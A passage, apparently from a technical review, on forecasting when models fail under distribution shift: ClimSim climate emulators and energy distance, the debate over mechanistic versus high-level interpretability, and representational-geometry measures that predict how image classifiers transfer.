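The same study examined how quickly emulators get worse as their inputs become less familiar. It used ClimSim, a ten-year simulation in which a detailed cloud model runs inside each large grid box. The researchers trained seven architectures on each of four seasons in each of four regions, with three random seeds, for a total of 336 emulators. They tested each emulator on the other three seasons in its region.

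They measured the difference between two seasons with the energy distance,

ED = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where X and X′ are random inputs from one season, Y and Y′ are random inputs from the other, and E is an average. Suppose one season's values are 0 and 2 and the other's are 3 and 5, all equally likely. The average gap between seasons is 3 and the average gap within each season is 1, so the distance is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. It is zero only when the distributions are identical.

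To allow for differences in how predictable the seasons are, the researchers calculated a relative error,

e_r(i, j) = (error on season j after training on season i) / (error on season j after training on season j).

If an emulator trained on winter has an error of 3 in summer and one trained on summer has an error of 2 there, the relative error is 1.5.

Relative error tended to grow with energy distance in every region and for every architecture. The correlation between the distance and the logarithm of relative error was 0.45 to 0.57 within regions and 0.34 to 0.54 within architectures. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, so the distance is a rough warning at best. Computing it requires inputs from the new season but not the correct outputs.

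Some exceptions occurred because the distance counts differences in variables that hardly matter for a given output. Emulators trained on winter predicted surface radiation better in spring than in autumn, although spring was further from winter overall. Most of the difference in accuracy came from the infrared radiation reaching the ground. This depends mainly on temperature and humidity, and spring was closer to winter in both. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues identified the relevant variables from physics. Weighting each variable by a trained emulator's sensitivity to it would test whether looking inside the emulator improves the forecast.

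### Robustness at the cost of accuracy

For surface radiation, the researchers also built a physical model with 38 adjustable parameters. It uses standard relations for sunlight and heat radiation, with separate formulas for clear and cloudy skies. When the season changed, its relative error rose much less than that of two neural networks with about 8 million weights each. But it was much less accurate than the networks in the season used for fitting.

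They then designed a network that keeps the physical model's structure without its fixed formulas. Separate small networks, called experts, handle clear and cloudy skies for each of the two kinds of radiation, and each receives only the inputs relevant to its task. Apart from a separate rule for sunlight at night, the prediction is

ŷ = (1 − α) · f_clear(x) + α · f_cloudy(x),

where α is the degree of cloudiness, calculated by the physical model. This network held up better than the ordinary networks and was more accurate than the physical model in the training season. The improvement came from knowledge of the atmosphere, which told the designers how to divide the task.

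Robustness in this sense doesn't guarantee accuracy. If one model's error rises from 1 to 2 and another's rises from 3 to 3.3, the second is more robust but worse in both seasons. In the experiment, the ordinary fully connected network deteriorated more steeply than the more robust models but was more accurate in every season. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues leave open which kind of model is preferable for an unknown climate.

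### The dispute over method

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that high-level patterns predict complex systems better than detailed mechanisms do. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following individual molecules, and psychologists explain decisions without tracing each neuron. This objection is milder than the irreducibility argument because it allows useful higher-level shortcuts.

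They argue more specifically that an explanation short enough for a person to use will leave out exceptions, and that dangerous behaviour often occurs in exceptional cases. The weights of an advanced model can take up terabytes, while a usable explanation may have to fit in a paragraph. If a short explanation did capture everything, they add, developers could probably replace the model with a much smaller one.

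They also point to earlier explanations that failed on new data. In a 2021 study of BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared on another dataset. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. The components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

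The comparison with weather only partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion. Conventional weather models leave out molecules, but they solve equations for how air moves, which is a mechanistic account at a coarser level. Hendrycks and Hiscott also go beyond behaviour. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers interpret patterns of activity across many neurons and change them to control a model. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how detailed an internal explanation should be.

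Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic in an April 2025 essay, predicting an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a brain scan shows which regions are active, not how each neuron contributes to a thought, so the comparison favours their approach. A commenter on their essay partly agreed. In a small language model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the commenter's team had found that 13 of 15 individual features had almost no causal effect, but some groups of features that were active together had effects two to seven times as large as that of the best single feature. The commenter concluded that mechanistic tools can also find high-level patterns. The team measured the effects of edits, so the results don't show that the groups predict behaviour on new data.

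Another argument for looking inside is that behavioural tests can't cover inputs nobody has thought of. A tester who doesn't suspect a shortcut may never write the example that exposes it, whereas an explanation of the network might suggest that example. Researchers found the "@@" failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way, although trying arbitrary strings exposed similar failures. But researchers also derive their explanations from inputs that someone chose, and they can miss a mechanism that is inactive on all of them, just as testers can.

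### Both kinds of forecast on the same models

Comparisons of methods on the same models have had mixed results so far. On the bracket networks, training settings predicted out-of-distribution behavior better than attention patterns did, unless the settings were new. On image classifiers, Banerjee and colleagues' circuit score predicted it better than validation accuracy did.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* compares internal measurements with ID accuracy for two kinds of shift. The activations for each category of image form a cloud of points just before the network's final layer. The paper measures the effective dimension D of these clouds, which is roughly the number of directions of variation that matter for telling categories apart. It also measures their radius R and their "utility" Ψ, which is low when the network has compressed the clouds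 inefficiently. For P categories, the number of dimensions needed to separate them is

N = P·D / [Ψ(1 + R⁻²)].

A smaller D makes the training categories easier to separate, but the researchers found that networks with low D and low Ψ performed worse on new categories, perhaps because they had kept only the features the training categories required. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, these measurements predicted performance on new categories much better than ID accuracy did.

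The researchers had to train a new final layer on labelled examples before they could test a network on new categories, so the result measures how useful the network's features are for another task. When they tested the original networks on corrupted versions of familiar images, in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one.

They then applied the measurements to published ImageNet models that come with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 architectures, the measurements gave a clear prediction of which set would do better on nine other image datasets. The prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent), while choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37 per cent of the time.

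A score that far below half means that the older weights usually transferred better. Always choosing them would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67 per cent, without measuring the network's internals. The measurements' seven additional successes all came from WideResNet, the only architecture for which they favoured the newer weights. Someone choosing between the two sets in advance wouldn't have known to prefer the older one, but a few trials on other datasets could have shown the pattern.
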